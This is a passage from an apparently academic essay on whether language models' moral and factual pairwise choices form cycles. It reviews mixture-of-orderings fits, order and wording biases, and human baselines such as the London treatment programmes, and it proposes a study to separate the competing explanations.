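The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five sets of scores. To produce an answer, the fitted model draws set k with probability π_k. It then flips a fair coin with probability α_k, and otherwise chooses according to the scores. The probability of choosing A over B is therefore

P(A over B) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(θ_k(A) − θ_k(B))))]

where θ_k(A) is A's score in set k. The coin flips allow for a model that says it is choosing at random.

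Some sets may have very little weight, so Chawla and colleagues report an effective number of orderings:

exp(−Σ π_k log π_k)

This number equals 1 if one ordering has all the weight, and 5 if five orderings have equal weight. The table lists it for each task, along with the Moral Machine task's median excess deficit over the eight conditions.

| Respondent | Excess deficit, Moral Machine (points) | Orderings, Moral Machine | Orderings, jokes | Orderings, city populations | Orderings, half-lives |
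|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.6 | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| People | – | 2.57 | – | – | – |

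\* The fitting procedure did not converge reliably.

DeepSeek-R1's figure of 4.89 is close to the maximum of five. In tests on artificial data, Chawla and colleagues' method recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five. So the exact number of orderings is uncertain, although DeepSeek-R1's answers are clearly hard to fit with one set of scores.

The human figure comes from pooled Moral Machine answers. One ordering accounts for 59% of the comparisons and tends to rank saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. A second, with 26%, ranks saving doctors and executives above saving children and pregnant women. A third, with the remaining 15%, has no clear interpretation. These percentages are shares of answers, not of people.

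Gemma 4 has a single ordering, which resembles the largest human ordering with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 has about two, and neither matches either of the two main human orderings. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b share an ordering on the Moral Machine task, even though their overall rankings differ.

To check whether the mixture was just fitting noise, the researchers hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture to the rest, and predicted the hidden choice rates. They repeated this until they had hidden every pair once. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single set of scores, with or without coin flips. Its advantage was largest on the Moral Machine and half-life tasks.

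The prediction test shows that one set of scores is often too simple. However, Chawla and colleagues did not compare the mixture with other models more flexible than a single set of scores, such as one ranking with unequal noise or Huang, Li and colleagues' reward model with a cyclic component. Either might predict the hidden choices equally well without several orderings.

### Whether the orderings are perspectives

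The same method finds several orderings on questions of fact as well as on moral choices, where it is plausible to call them perspectives. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings, which together have 41% of the weight, and 41st in the ordering with the most weight. These orderings are not plausibly different value systems. Chawla and colleagues call the factual results "structured confusion", meaning persistent errors about particular items, and apply the idea of plural values only to moral and aesthetic choices.

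The fitted model does not distinguish the two. Its formula is the same for cities and for people in the road, so the interpretation depends on what the researchers know about the task. A language model could be confused about a moral dilemma too, for example by sometimes overlooking that a pedestrian is crossing illegally. Showing that an ordering reflects a value would require other evidence, such as a matching justification in the model's written reasoning. Chawla and colleagues suggest studying this reasoning but leave it to future work.

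Their results also show that failing strong stochastic transitivity does not establish a mixture of orderings. Gemma 4 failed the test by more than gpt-oss-20b did on the Moral Machine task, yet the fit gave Gemma 4 one ordering and gpt-oss-20b nearly four. OLMo 3 had an excess deficit of 7.7 points on half-lives, but also only one ordering. Something other than a mixture must cause at least some of these deficits.

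One possibility is correlated noise, which Chawla and colleagues acknowledge they cannot distinguish from multiple orderings. If a model has one set of scores but weights age differently in each answer, its scores for an old man and an old woman rise and fall together. This produces a continuous range of slightly different rankings, which a method that fits up to five distinct rankings may divide into a few groups.

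The wordings may also account for some of the orderings, because the researchers fitted the mixture to answers pooled over all eight conditions. If a model had one fixed ranking when it played a role and another when it didn't, the fitted mixture could contain two orderings even though the model's ranking never varied within a condition.

Each answer came from a separate conversation, and the fitted model draws a new ordering for every answer. The data therefore cannot distinguish a language model that keeps one ordering throughout a conversation from one that switches orderings with every question. A parliament whose members each hold a consistent view is one explanation of the choice rates, but this experiment cannot show that such members exist.

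### The triangle inequality on moral choices

A violation of the triangle inequality would be a more serious problem for the mixture. Each set of scores in the formula is equivalent to a distribution of rankings, as is flipping a coin on every pair. The predicted rates around a possible cycle therefore cannot add up to more than 200%, whatever values the researchers fit. Chawla and colleagues do not report whether the real rates stay within this limit. For instance, if gpt-oss-20b chose the old woman over the athlete 90% of the time, the other two rates in the cycle would have to add up to more than 110% to exceed the limit.

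Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ran the missing test on different models. They asked each model which of two acts was morally worse. Each act was described briefly and violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others' physical well-being. In one set, a woman deliberately runs over a squirrel, and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for a rival team.

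Wasson and colleagues used six sets of seven acts, with 21 pairs in each. They presented every pair in both orders and analysed each order separately, so each model had 12 sets of choices. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, which made 60 sets in total. All five models answered without reasoning first. They read the probabilities that a model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token instead of sampling answers, so their choice probabilities contain no sampling error.

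The most probable answers fitted a ranking in 36 of the 60 sets and contained at least one cycle in the other 24. Random answers would almost never fit a ranking, because only 0.24% of the possible patterns for seven options are transitive. GPT-5.2's answers were transitive most often, in 10 of its 12 sets, followed by DeepSeek's in nine.

With seven options, satisfying the triangle inequality does not guarantee that a mixture of rankings can explain the probabilities, so Wasson and colleagues checked directly whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings could reproduce them. A mixture could do so in only 13 of the 60 sets. Five of these were from GPT-5.2, five from DeepSeek and three from Grok, with none from Gemini or Llama.

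A model can fail this test without having cyclic preferences. Suppose it picks A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 97% of the time. Its answers nearly always follow the ranking A, B, C, but the triangle sum is 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.03 = 2.01, just above the limit of 2. Even this small excess counts as a failure, and the number of failures doesn't show how large they were. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's moral choices come from a mixture of orderings.

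Averaging each model's probabilities over the six sets and both orders changed the results. Four of the five models then had transitive most probable answers, and a mixture of orderings could explain their choice probabilities. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. Gemini was one of the four, although a mixture could not explain its probabilities in any individual set. No model's averaged ranking matched its ranking in any single set.

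This happens because an average of several mixtures is itself a mixture. Averaging can therefore hide a violation of the triangle inequality but can never create one. It can both hide and create cycles in the most probable answers, as an example from Wasson and colleagues shows:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% | ranking A, B, C |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% | ranking B, C, A |
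| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | cycle |

If the two rows were two wordings of the same questions, the cycle in the average would be a majority cycle among wordings. The same could happen when researchers pool answers across prompts, as Chawla and colleagues did. They pooled less than Wasson and colleagues, who averaged over different acts as well as different orders. But a mixture that fits pooled answers may not describe the answers to any single wording.

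Llama 4 was the exception, with 11 of the 35 triples in its averaged answers listed as cyclic by Wasson and colleagues. A respondent who flipped a coin for each pair would average 8.75 cyclic triples, and the maximum possible is 14.

### Models as single decision-makers

Other researchers have asked how well a single ranking describes a model's preferences, and have often found a very close fit. The best-known example is Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They generally asked each question ten times, with the options in both orders. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm to choose the most informative ones.

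They then fitted a score to each outcome, with normally distributed noise. If μ is an outcome's average score and σ² its variance, the probability of choosing A over B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The scores predicted choices better for more capable models. The probability that a random triple formed a cycle also fell sharply with scale, to less than 1% for the largest models.

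This conflicts less directly with the results of Chawla and colleagues than it seems to. They cite this model as one that assumes equal noise, but its variance can differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Then A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, even though the outcome with the higher average score wins most of the time in every pair.

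The two approaches are also mathematically similar, because a single utility with random noise is itself a mixture of orderings. These orderings vary around one central ranking in the approach of Mazeika and colleagues, and can vary around several in that of Chawla and colleagues. Neither approach can correctly describe a language model whose choice rates violate the triangle inequality.

The cycle rate is low partly because the outcomes are so varied. Most people would also find it easy to rank a kayak, $500,000 and an asteroid impact, and three outcomes drawn at random from the list are rarely close in value. Few of the outcomes are like those in a choice between two people in the road. A rate below 1% on this list is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model would cycle on difficult moral choices.

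More recent models give similar results on similar tasks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and fits one utility function to each model's choices among outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. These functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the models passed the study's transitivity checks.

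A model with high accuracy could still have frequent cycles, because one reversed choice between the top and bottom items of a ranking can make many triples cyclic. Accuracy also does not measure how often the model makes each choice, so it does not show the uneven rates that Chawla and colleagues measured.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests the same idea by changing the options in steps. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A to A, it should also prefer the improved version to B. The paper finds that current models are less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues had suggested, and that reasoning matters more for coherence than scale does. Comparing several versions of one option deliberately creates close choices, which are rare in random triples from a varied list.

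Two studies apply stricter tests from psychology and economics. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 five sets of gambles, including Tversky's. They presented the gambles in six formats and collected 20 answers per pair in each format, ten for each order of the two gambles. They tested weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of orderings separately for every model, set and format, 600 tests in all.

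Only 11 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture. All 11 involved versions that Meta had trained further to hold conversations or follow instructions, and seven came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six used questions that showed probabilities as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign, although the other formats described the same gambles.

These results are consistent with the idea that further training can exaggerate the choice rates a model learns from text, but don't establish it. The versions without this training may have passed because they had no preferences. A model that always answers "1" picks each gamble half the time once researchers combine the two orders of presentation, and a mixture of orderings fits those rates perfectly.

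In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) tested language models with the axiom that Guzmán and colleagues applied to people. The questions concerned five moral statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In each of 160 rounds, a model chose one combination of answers to all five statements from a list. The lists differed, so a model could contradict its earlier choices. Seror compared each model's consistency with that of 1,000 simulated respondents who chose at random from the same lists.

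Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of the random respondents. About two would have been if all 39 had chosen randomly, so at least some of the models were not choosing at random. Most did not do clearly better than chance, whereas most of the people whom Guzmán and colleagues tested had no violations. But the tasks were very different, since people divided sacrifices between two groups and the models compared long lists of numbers. One model sometimes noted that it had chosen at random. Seror collected the data in October 2024, and developers have since replaced the models.

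### Order and wording

A model's most probable answers can form a cycle because of the order in which researchers list the options. Suppose a model gives options A, B and C scores of 1, 2 and 3, and adds a bonus of 1.5 to whichever option comes first. If the questions list A before B, B before C, and A before C, the bonus reverses the two differences of 1 but not the difference of 2. The model then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Its underlying scores are transitive, and asking each question in both orders would remove the cycle.

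This weakens one of the checks by Chawla and colleagues. They analysed each order separately, so the lower-numbered option in their list always came first in one analysis and always second in the other. A preference for the first position could then produce violations within every condition. Their main analysis guards against this by combining both orders, but it also combines four wordings. Balancing the order within each wording would address both concerns.

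Order effects can be large even in widely used models. In Wasson and colleagues' experiment, reversing the order changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. Grok judged running over the squirrel the worst of seven acts in one order and the second-least bad in the other.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret some order effects as a way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" whether the first option was $3,000 or a car, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Treating "always A" as an even split also made the fitted utilities more accurate across many models. This supports their interpretation, although a small fixed bonus for the first option would produce the same pattern.

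Wording can have a similar effect. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) presented 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in more than 1.3 million separate conversations, sometimes asking whether the model approved of an action and sometimes whether it opposed the action. A model with a settled view should say yes to one question and no to the other.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias. On a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 is the strongest possible pull towards "no", it scored −0.91 when "no" was the second option. Huang also reversed the options, and attributed −0.70 of this score to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position.

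Such a bias could produce answers that look like preferences but reveal nothing about the model's moral views. Suppose a model answers no to everything, and a researcher asks whether a car should spare A rather than B, B rather than C, and C rather than A. The answers imply that the model prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, which is a cycle. If the last question instead asks about sparing A rather than C, the model appears to rank C first, B second, and A third.

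Swapping approve and oppose can miss some biases. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning scored only −0.08 on the same measure, but it leaned towards the affirmative answer by 0.42 when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels and balanced the labels and their order. Chawla and colleagues gave their options random letters, which avoids a bias towards particular words. But they asked only whom to sacrifice, so they could not tell whether asking whom to save would give the opposite ranking.

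These biases matter most when a model is nearly undecided, which is also when cycles are most likely. Huang describes the probability of endorsing an action as

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

where θ is the model's view of the action, m is the strength of the bias, and s determines how gradually the answer changes as θ changes. The sign before m depends on which way the question's form pushes the answer. If θ is zero and m equals s, the bias alone raises the probability to 73%. If θ is three times s, the model endorses the action 98% of the time with the bias in its favour and 88% of the time with the bias against it.

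The same formula can produce a false cycle when applied to three evenly balanced pairs. If the form of each question favours the next answer in the cycle, the three rates are 73% each and add up to 219%. This exceeds the limit for any mixture of orderings, even though the model has no preference. A violation of the triangle inequality is therefore evidence about a model's preferences only if researchers have first balanced the order and wording.

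Letting models answer in free text can avoid some of these problems. Huang had models state a decision in their own words and had another model classify it. Two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the decisions closely matched the views the models expressed on numerical scales. Researchers could use the same method for the pairs in a possible cycle, though it would still be wise to balance the order of the options.

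### Which models the evidence covers

Among the studies that test transitivity on moral choices, Wasson and colleagues' study includes the strongest models. They collected the data between January and April 2026, and developers have since released more capable models. Because the method needs token probabilities, the study can't include Claude, for which Anthropic does not provide them, or measure a model's choices after reasoning. Huang's study covers newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, but each dilemma has only two courses of action, so the answers can't reveal a cycle.

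*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when the models judged long answers to questions. These rates cannot substitute for cycle rates on moral choices, because a model that reliably recognises the better answer may still have no settled preference about whom to save.

No published study appears to report a cycle rate on moral choices for a leading model that reasons before it answers. Huang's results suggest that rates from models without reasoning are a poor substitute. Reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias by 0.70 but barely changed GPT-5.6-Luna's. Repeated sampling would work for reasoning models, since it requires only their final answers.

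## What each comparison would show

Suppose a language model answers questions about the London treatment programmes, and its most probable answers are A over B, B over C, and C over A. Compared with individuals, this model is in a minority. About two-fifths of the participants had at least one cycle among the five programmes. In the results of Voorhoeve and colleagues, only 22.8% preferred both A to B and C to A, so at most 22.8% had the model's whole cycle. However, the model's answers match the majority's on all three pairs.

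Suppose another model ranks the programmes C, A, B. Like most participants, it has no cycle, but it disagrees with the majority about B and C. Any other ranking would also contradict the majority on at least one pair, because the majority's preferences form a cycle and a ranking cannot contain one.

Scoring a model by how many individuals agree with it does not avoid this conflict. On average, 56.9% of participants agree with each of the cyclic model's answers, while the best possible ranking, C, A, B, reaches 54.0%. The cyclic model scores higher because it gives the majority's answer to every pair, which no ranking can do. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) uses a score of this kind in a study of invented words, comparing the most common of a model's three answers with each participant's answer. This is reasonable for unconnected questions, but for the three pairs of a triple it turns a comparison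 with individuals into a comparison with the majority.

### Comparing a model with individuals

A comparison with individuals tests whether a model is as coherent as a person. The main argument for it is that people use a model as a single adviser. Chawla and colleagues point out that a user receives one sampled response rather than an average of many. A user who asks about three related choices has to act on three sampled responses. People expect consistency from anyone who makes decisions on their behalf.

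Wasson and colleagues cite the "money pump" argument for consistency. Suppose a health service follows an adviser who prefers programme A to B, B to C, and C to A. The service is willing to pay a small amount to switch to a programme the adviser prefers. It starts with C, pays to switch to B, pays again to switch to A, and pays a third time to switch back to C, the programme it started with.

This argument counts against cycles however common they are in people, but a human baseline still matters to anyone deciding whether a model should replace a person. If a model cycles on 5% of triples and the doctor it would replace cycles on 10%, the model's cycles are a poor reason to keep the doctor. Wasson and colleagues don't use a human baseline because they ask only whether a model's choices have a consistent structure.

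A low cycle rate is also limited evidence of good moral judgement. Wasson and colleagues note that a process with no moral content can produce a perfectly consistent ranking. A model that always chose the option with the longer description would never cycle if no two descriptions had the same length.

A user could receive cyclic advice from a model even if its most probable answers contain no cycle. Wasson and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which a model had to follow a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. Only eight of the 60 sets of choices passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. None of DeepSeek V3.2's sets passed, although its most probable answers usually fitted a ranking.

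One objection to this baseline is that comparing a single model with an average person can be misleading. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) recommends placing an AI system within the whole distribution of human performance instead. In London, the average participant cycled on between 4% and 20% of triples, so a model that cycled on 10% could be close to average. But 47 of the 79 participants had no cycles, so the model would be less consistent than about 60% of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the model's position in the distribution, which requires no extra data.

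Testing more models does not necessarily solve the problem, because models tend to give similar answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of a category, such as a fruit. When each model's most frequent answer counted as one vote, the top answer received 75% of the votes, compared with 34% for the top answer among people. The human data came from American undergraduates who each listed several examples in about 2004, so the procedures differed, but the gap is large.

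This similarity reduces the information that each extra model provides. If the cycle rates of n models all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. At a correlation of 0.5, 105 models are worth about two. That correlation is only an illustration, since the census measured word choices rather than cycles.

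Similarity between models matters for claims about language models in general, but not for deciding whether to use one particular model. Researchers making general claims can group models by developer and check whether the result holds across groups.

Another objection is that a person questioned in one sitting remembers earlier questions and may try to stay consistent, while a model asked each question in a fresh conversation has no memory of the earlier ones. Spacing questions out, as the London experimenters did, reduces this difference. In the gambling experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, each student made 818 choices. The software rotated between three sets of gambles and a fourth set of distractors, and it never showed a pair that had appeared in the last five trials from the same set.

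A model's answers in fresh conversations are therefore roughly comparable to one person's answers on many well-separated occasions. The match is imperfect because people's answers drift over the course of such an experiment, as Birnbaum found.

To compare a model with a person who answers in one sitting, researchers can ask the model all the questions in one conversation. The model then has the advantage of access to the exact text of its earlier answers, so the fairest comparison would give people a written record of theirs too. Regenwetter and colleagues mention older experiments in which people could go back and change earlier choices. They consider this a problem for statistical tests that assume independent answers, but such a design would suit a comparison with a model in one conversation.

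### Comparing a model with a majority

A comparison with a majority tests whether a model reproduces a population's pattern of choices. The argument for it is that the model learned from a population. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should decide whether they are modelling one person or many, and recommends comparing models trained on many people's data with the distribution of answers in a population.

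Ying and colleagues consider this especially important for subjective questions, which have no agreed correct answer. They asked 117 people to answer questions from nine AI benchmarks. On one about whether actions are morally permissible, their answers matched the benchmark's answer key only 72% of the time.

However, this argument supports comparing whole distributions rather than majorities. Ying and colleagues criticise benchmarks that reduce people's answers to a majority vote, because this hides disagreement. A model that chose A over B 58% of the time and one that chose A 99% of the time would both match the London majority on that pair, but the second would badly misrepresent how divided people were.

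Models often give nearly the same answer every time. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) sampled a model at a temperature of 1 and found that it gave the highest possible rating in every trial that used the word "only", while people's ratings varied. The paper concludes that sampling one model many times is not equivalent to sampling many people. A model's most probable answers can still be compared with majority choices, but this difference makes the percentages behind them hard to compare.

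A more basic objection is that, because of McGarvey's theorem, a match is informative only once researchers have measured the choices of a particular population. A model that guessed at random would match all three pairwise majority choices among three options one time in eight, but all ten among five options only about one time in a thousand.

Close agreement doesn't show that a model has reproduced the population's cycles. The ranking E, C, D, A, B agrees with the London majority on nine of the ten pairs, all but B and C. Every majority cycle in the experiment depends on that pair, so a model could agree with the majority on 90% of pairs and have no cycles.

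The vote on that pair was also too close for a sample of 79 people to show which option a majority of the population preferred. If 54.4% of a population preferred B to C, a survey would need about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant majority.

Averaging can also create a misleading match. Wasson and colleagues found averaged rankings, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom, that resemble those of most people in the human study on which they based their experiment. But those rankings did not appear in any of the models' individual sets. A comparison with a majority therefore needs to give the model and the people the same options and analyse each set separately.

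It is also unclear which population to compare the model with. The candidates include the people who wrote the training text, the annotators who judged the model's responses, the people who use the model, and the public its advice affects. Some of the writers are dead, so nobody can survey them all. The public is easier to survey, but most of its members may have contributed little to the model's training.

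We may learn little about one group from even a well-run study of another. Voorhoeve and colleagues caution against generalising from their participants, who were mostly students at a highly selective university. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That standard is reasonable for comparing cognitive abilities, but a survey of moral preferences that used it would leave out members of the public with less schooling.

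The purpose of the comparison can determine which population to use. To explain where a model's cycle came from, researchers need people as similar as possible to the writers and annotators. To find out whether the model's advice reflects the views of the people it affects, they need a sample of those people. They should name the population in advance, because trying several makes a chance match more likely. If four populations had unrelated majority preferences, a model that guessed at random on three pairs would match at least one population on all three 41% of the time.

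Matching a majority cycle may explain a model's advice without making it good advice. Voorhoeve and colleagues argue that people's choices between similar programmes are untrustworthy. Almost half of the participants (49.4%) preferred programme A, which helps a larger and healthier group but reduces total well-being, to programme B. The same people also preferred raising the well-being of ten very ill people by 0.95 each to raising that of 50 healthier people by 0.20 each, which sacrifices some total well-being to help the smaller and sicker group.

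Voorhoeve and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to use these questions to discover the public's moral views. A model that copied the majority would copy this inconsistency too.

Popular support can justify each of the majority's choices between two programmes, but it gives no guidance when A, B and C are all available, because a majority would prefer another programme to whichever one the model recommended. The majority baseline is more useful for predicting what people will choose. A model that simulates a survey should reproduce a majority cycle if the survey would contain one.

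A model can also report a population's preferences without adopting them. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared two ways of getting a distribution of human answers from a model: sampling many simulated individuals and asking the model to state the distribution directly. Most general-purpose models were more accurate with the second method. Researchers could therefore ask a model separately what share of people would choose each programme and which programme it recommends. If its estimates correctly described a majority cycle while its recommendations followed a ranking, the model would be informative about the population and consistent in its own recommendations.

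### Comparing a model with a different person for each pair

A third possible baseline is the composite respondent, whose answer to each pair comes from a different randomly chosen person. This is the human counterpart of asking a model each pair once, in a fresh conversation. If the shares of the population with each of the preferences in a cycle are p, q and r, a composite respondent's answers form a cycle, in one direction or the other, with probability

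pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r)

For A, B and C in the London experiment, this is about 26%.

The majority baseline requires only the share of people who choose each option in each pair. Researchers can therefore calculate it from pooled data such as the Moral Machine's, even though few of its users answered all three pairs in any triple.

It also prevents an unfair comparison. A model that copied the London participants' choice rates exactly would cycle more often in fresh conversations than the participants did. A researcher who compared the two cycle rates would conclude that the model was less coherent than people.

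One objection is that people would not want an adviser that answered each question as if it were a different person. Ying and colleagues argue that a model simulating a particular person should be as internally consistent as that person, and that the variety in a population should come from combining many consistent simulations rather than from "a single, self-inconsistent set of samples".

*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) provides evidence that models can fall short of this standard. It scored language models as substitutes for survey respondents, partly on how well they reproduced individuals' profiles of answers. For comparison, it also scored answers drawn independently for each question from the overall human distribution, a method that preserves no individual's profile. These answers still scored 0.49 on that part of the test, above the median for the language models that generated written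 answers.

The random-person baseline is better as a control than as a goal. It shows how many cycles would arise just from combining different people's answers, so the model's cycle rate needs another explanation only if it is higher than this baseline.

Comparing only cycle rates is a weak test, even as a control. A model that had no preferences and guessed would produce cycles on 25% of triples, close to people's 26% on A, B and C, so it would appear to match them very well. Choice rates for individual pairs are more revealing. For example, 77.2% of the London participants preferred E to A, while a model that guessed would choose E half the time.

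### Choosing the right human comparison

Each way of questioning a model has a human counterpart, and one of them has two.

| Questions to the model | Human counterpart | What a match supports | What a mismatch supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair in one conversation | One person in one sitting, with a record of earlier answers | The model is about as coherent as a person | More cycles suggest less coherence; fewer suggest more coherence, or a stronger tendency to agree with earlier answers |
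| Each pair once, in fresh conversations | A different random person for each pair | Combining people's answers would produce as many cycles | The model's choice rates differ from the population's, which does not show that it is more or less coherent than a person |
| Each pair many times, keeping the most probable answer | The majority of a named population | The model may have learned its choices from similar people | The model departs from this population on particular pairs, possibly because it is more consistent |
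| Each pair many times, keeping the most probable answer | One person's most common answers over many occasions | The model's usual preferences are about as consistent as a person's | The model's usual preferences are more or less consistent than a person's |

The last two rows use the same data from the model. Which one to use depends on whether the model's varying answers are more like one person changing their mind or many people disagreeing, and its most probable answers don't show which.

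Comparing across rows can be unfair to whichever side answered each question only once, because its occasional mistakes count while the other side's do not.

How people will use the model also matters. Wasson and colleagues suggest that a single, consistently applied ranking may be the right standard in high-stakes settings with a fixed protocol, but that a mixture of rankings may be more suitable for a model that serves people with different moral commitments. Song and colleagues likewise question whether developers should always enforce transitivity, since this could make a model too inflexible.

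### A study that could separate the explanations

One study could measure all of these baselines and also test why a model's answers form cycles. People and models would need to compare every possible pair from a set of options. Using five options instead of three would make a good fit much stronger evidence for a mixture of rankings. Such a mixture can explain 67% of all possible combinations of choice rates with three options, but Song and colleagues report that it can explain only 5% with five.

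The London programmes would be a natural starting point, because they produced a majority cycle. Researchers should change the numbers, since models may have seen the published results during training. They should also include a set of options not designed to produce cycles. Otherwise the results would exaggerate how often people and models cycle on moral choices.

The human panel could be 1,000 people from a population the researchers named in advance. Each person would answer all ten pairs in a set twice in one sitting, with unrelated choices in between. The researchers could count each person's cycles, find the majority's choice in each pair, and create composite respondents. The repeated questions would also let them estimate how often people make mistakes, as Birnbaum does. Half the panel could see their earlier answers, to match a model that answers within one conversation.

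A smaller group of 50 people could return for 15 sittings, so that each person judges each pair 30 times. If 5% of the population had a cyclic preference, a random group of 50 would include at least one such person 92% of the time.

The models should receive the same instructions and choose from the same answers as the people, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends for human baselines. The researchers would ask all the questions in each of 1,000 conversations, and separately ask about each pair in 1,000 fresh conversations. They would show the options in both orders equally often for every wording. They would use the fresh conversations to find the cycle rate for single answers and the most probable answers.

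The researchers would also need to know how closely two groups of people match each other. In *Probable but Not Valid*, two samples of 100 people differed so much on some measures that a language model could score higher than a second human sample. Comparing one half of the panel with the other would show how close a match the researchers could reasonably expect from a model.

Three explanations of a model's answers make different predictions. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10% of its comparisons between pairs of A, B and C. It might have the single ranking A, B, C. It might keep to one of Condorcet's three rankings throughout each conversation, using each ranking equally often across conversations. Or it might have a true cyclic preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

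| Result | Single ranking | Mixture of rankings | True cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answers | ranking | cycle | cycle |
| Sum of the three choice rates around the cycle | 190% | 190% | 270% |
| Cycle rate in fresh conversations | 9% | 30% | 73% |
| Cycle rate in one conversation, asking each pair once | 9% | 9% | 73% |
| Same cycle twice in one conversation | 0.7% | 0.7% | 53% |

The evidence would favour a single noisy ranking if the model's most probable answers fit one ranking, cycles were occasional and rarely recurred, and the same ranking accounted for most conversations. If different conversations followed different rankings, the model would have a mixture of rankings, even if its most probable answers fit just one.

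If the cycle rate falls sharply when the model answers every question in one conversation, that would be evidence for a mixture of rankings. In the table, the rate falls from 30% to 9% because the model no longer combines answers from different rankings. With a single ranking or a true cycle, the rate would stay the same.

A cycle that keeps returning within the same conversation would be evidence of a true cyclic preference. So would a cycle in the model's most probable answers whose three choice rates add up to more than 200%. Neither a mixture of rankings nor a single ranking with mistakes on fewer than half the answers could produce such a cycle. Random mistakes would only lower the mixture's total, by moving each rate towards 50%, provided that they were equally likely under every ranking. Even so, the model could have learned its cycle from people whose own preferences were transitive,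 if training had exaggerated the size of their majorities.

Repeating questions within a conversation could also settle cases that fresh conversations cannot, such as the earlier example of a model that gives each preference in a cycle 60% of the time. If the model has a true cycle and makes mistakes 40% of the time, it should change its answer to a repeated question 48% of the time. If it has a mixture of rankings, makes no mistakes and keeps to one ranking throughout a conversation, it should never change its answer.

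The main difficulty is again that a model may adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones, which could make it look like a mixture. Song and colleagues asked each question separately and suggested that future work test models over a history of choices. Such a test would need to rule out this effect.

Researchers could test whether a model has a mixture of rankings by copying a conversation, which is impossible with a person. They would first ask the model to explain how it weighs the number of patients against the severity of their illness, then make ten copies of that conversation and ask about a different pair of options in each. Every answer would come after the same explanation, but none could depend on an answer about another pair. If the model had a mixture of rankings, the ten answers should usually fit one ranking, and other explanations should lead to other rankings.

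Writing the explanation might make the model more consistent. To check, the researchers could average the choice rates over many explanations and compare them with the rates from ordinary fresh conversations. A large difference would mean the explanations had changed the model's preferences.

The meaning of a cycle in the model's most probable answers would then depend on the human results. Suppose the majority had the same cycle but few individuals did. If the model rarely cycled within a conversation, it would resemble a population of consistent people. If it repeated the majority's cycle within a conversation, it would be giving one user a combination of preferences that few people held. The match with the majority might explain how the model acquired the cycle, but the model would still be less coherent than most individuals. If many individuals had the cycle too, as some did in London,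 the model could have learned it directly from them, and Condorcet's paradox would not be needed to explain it.
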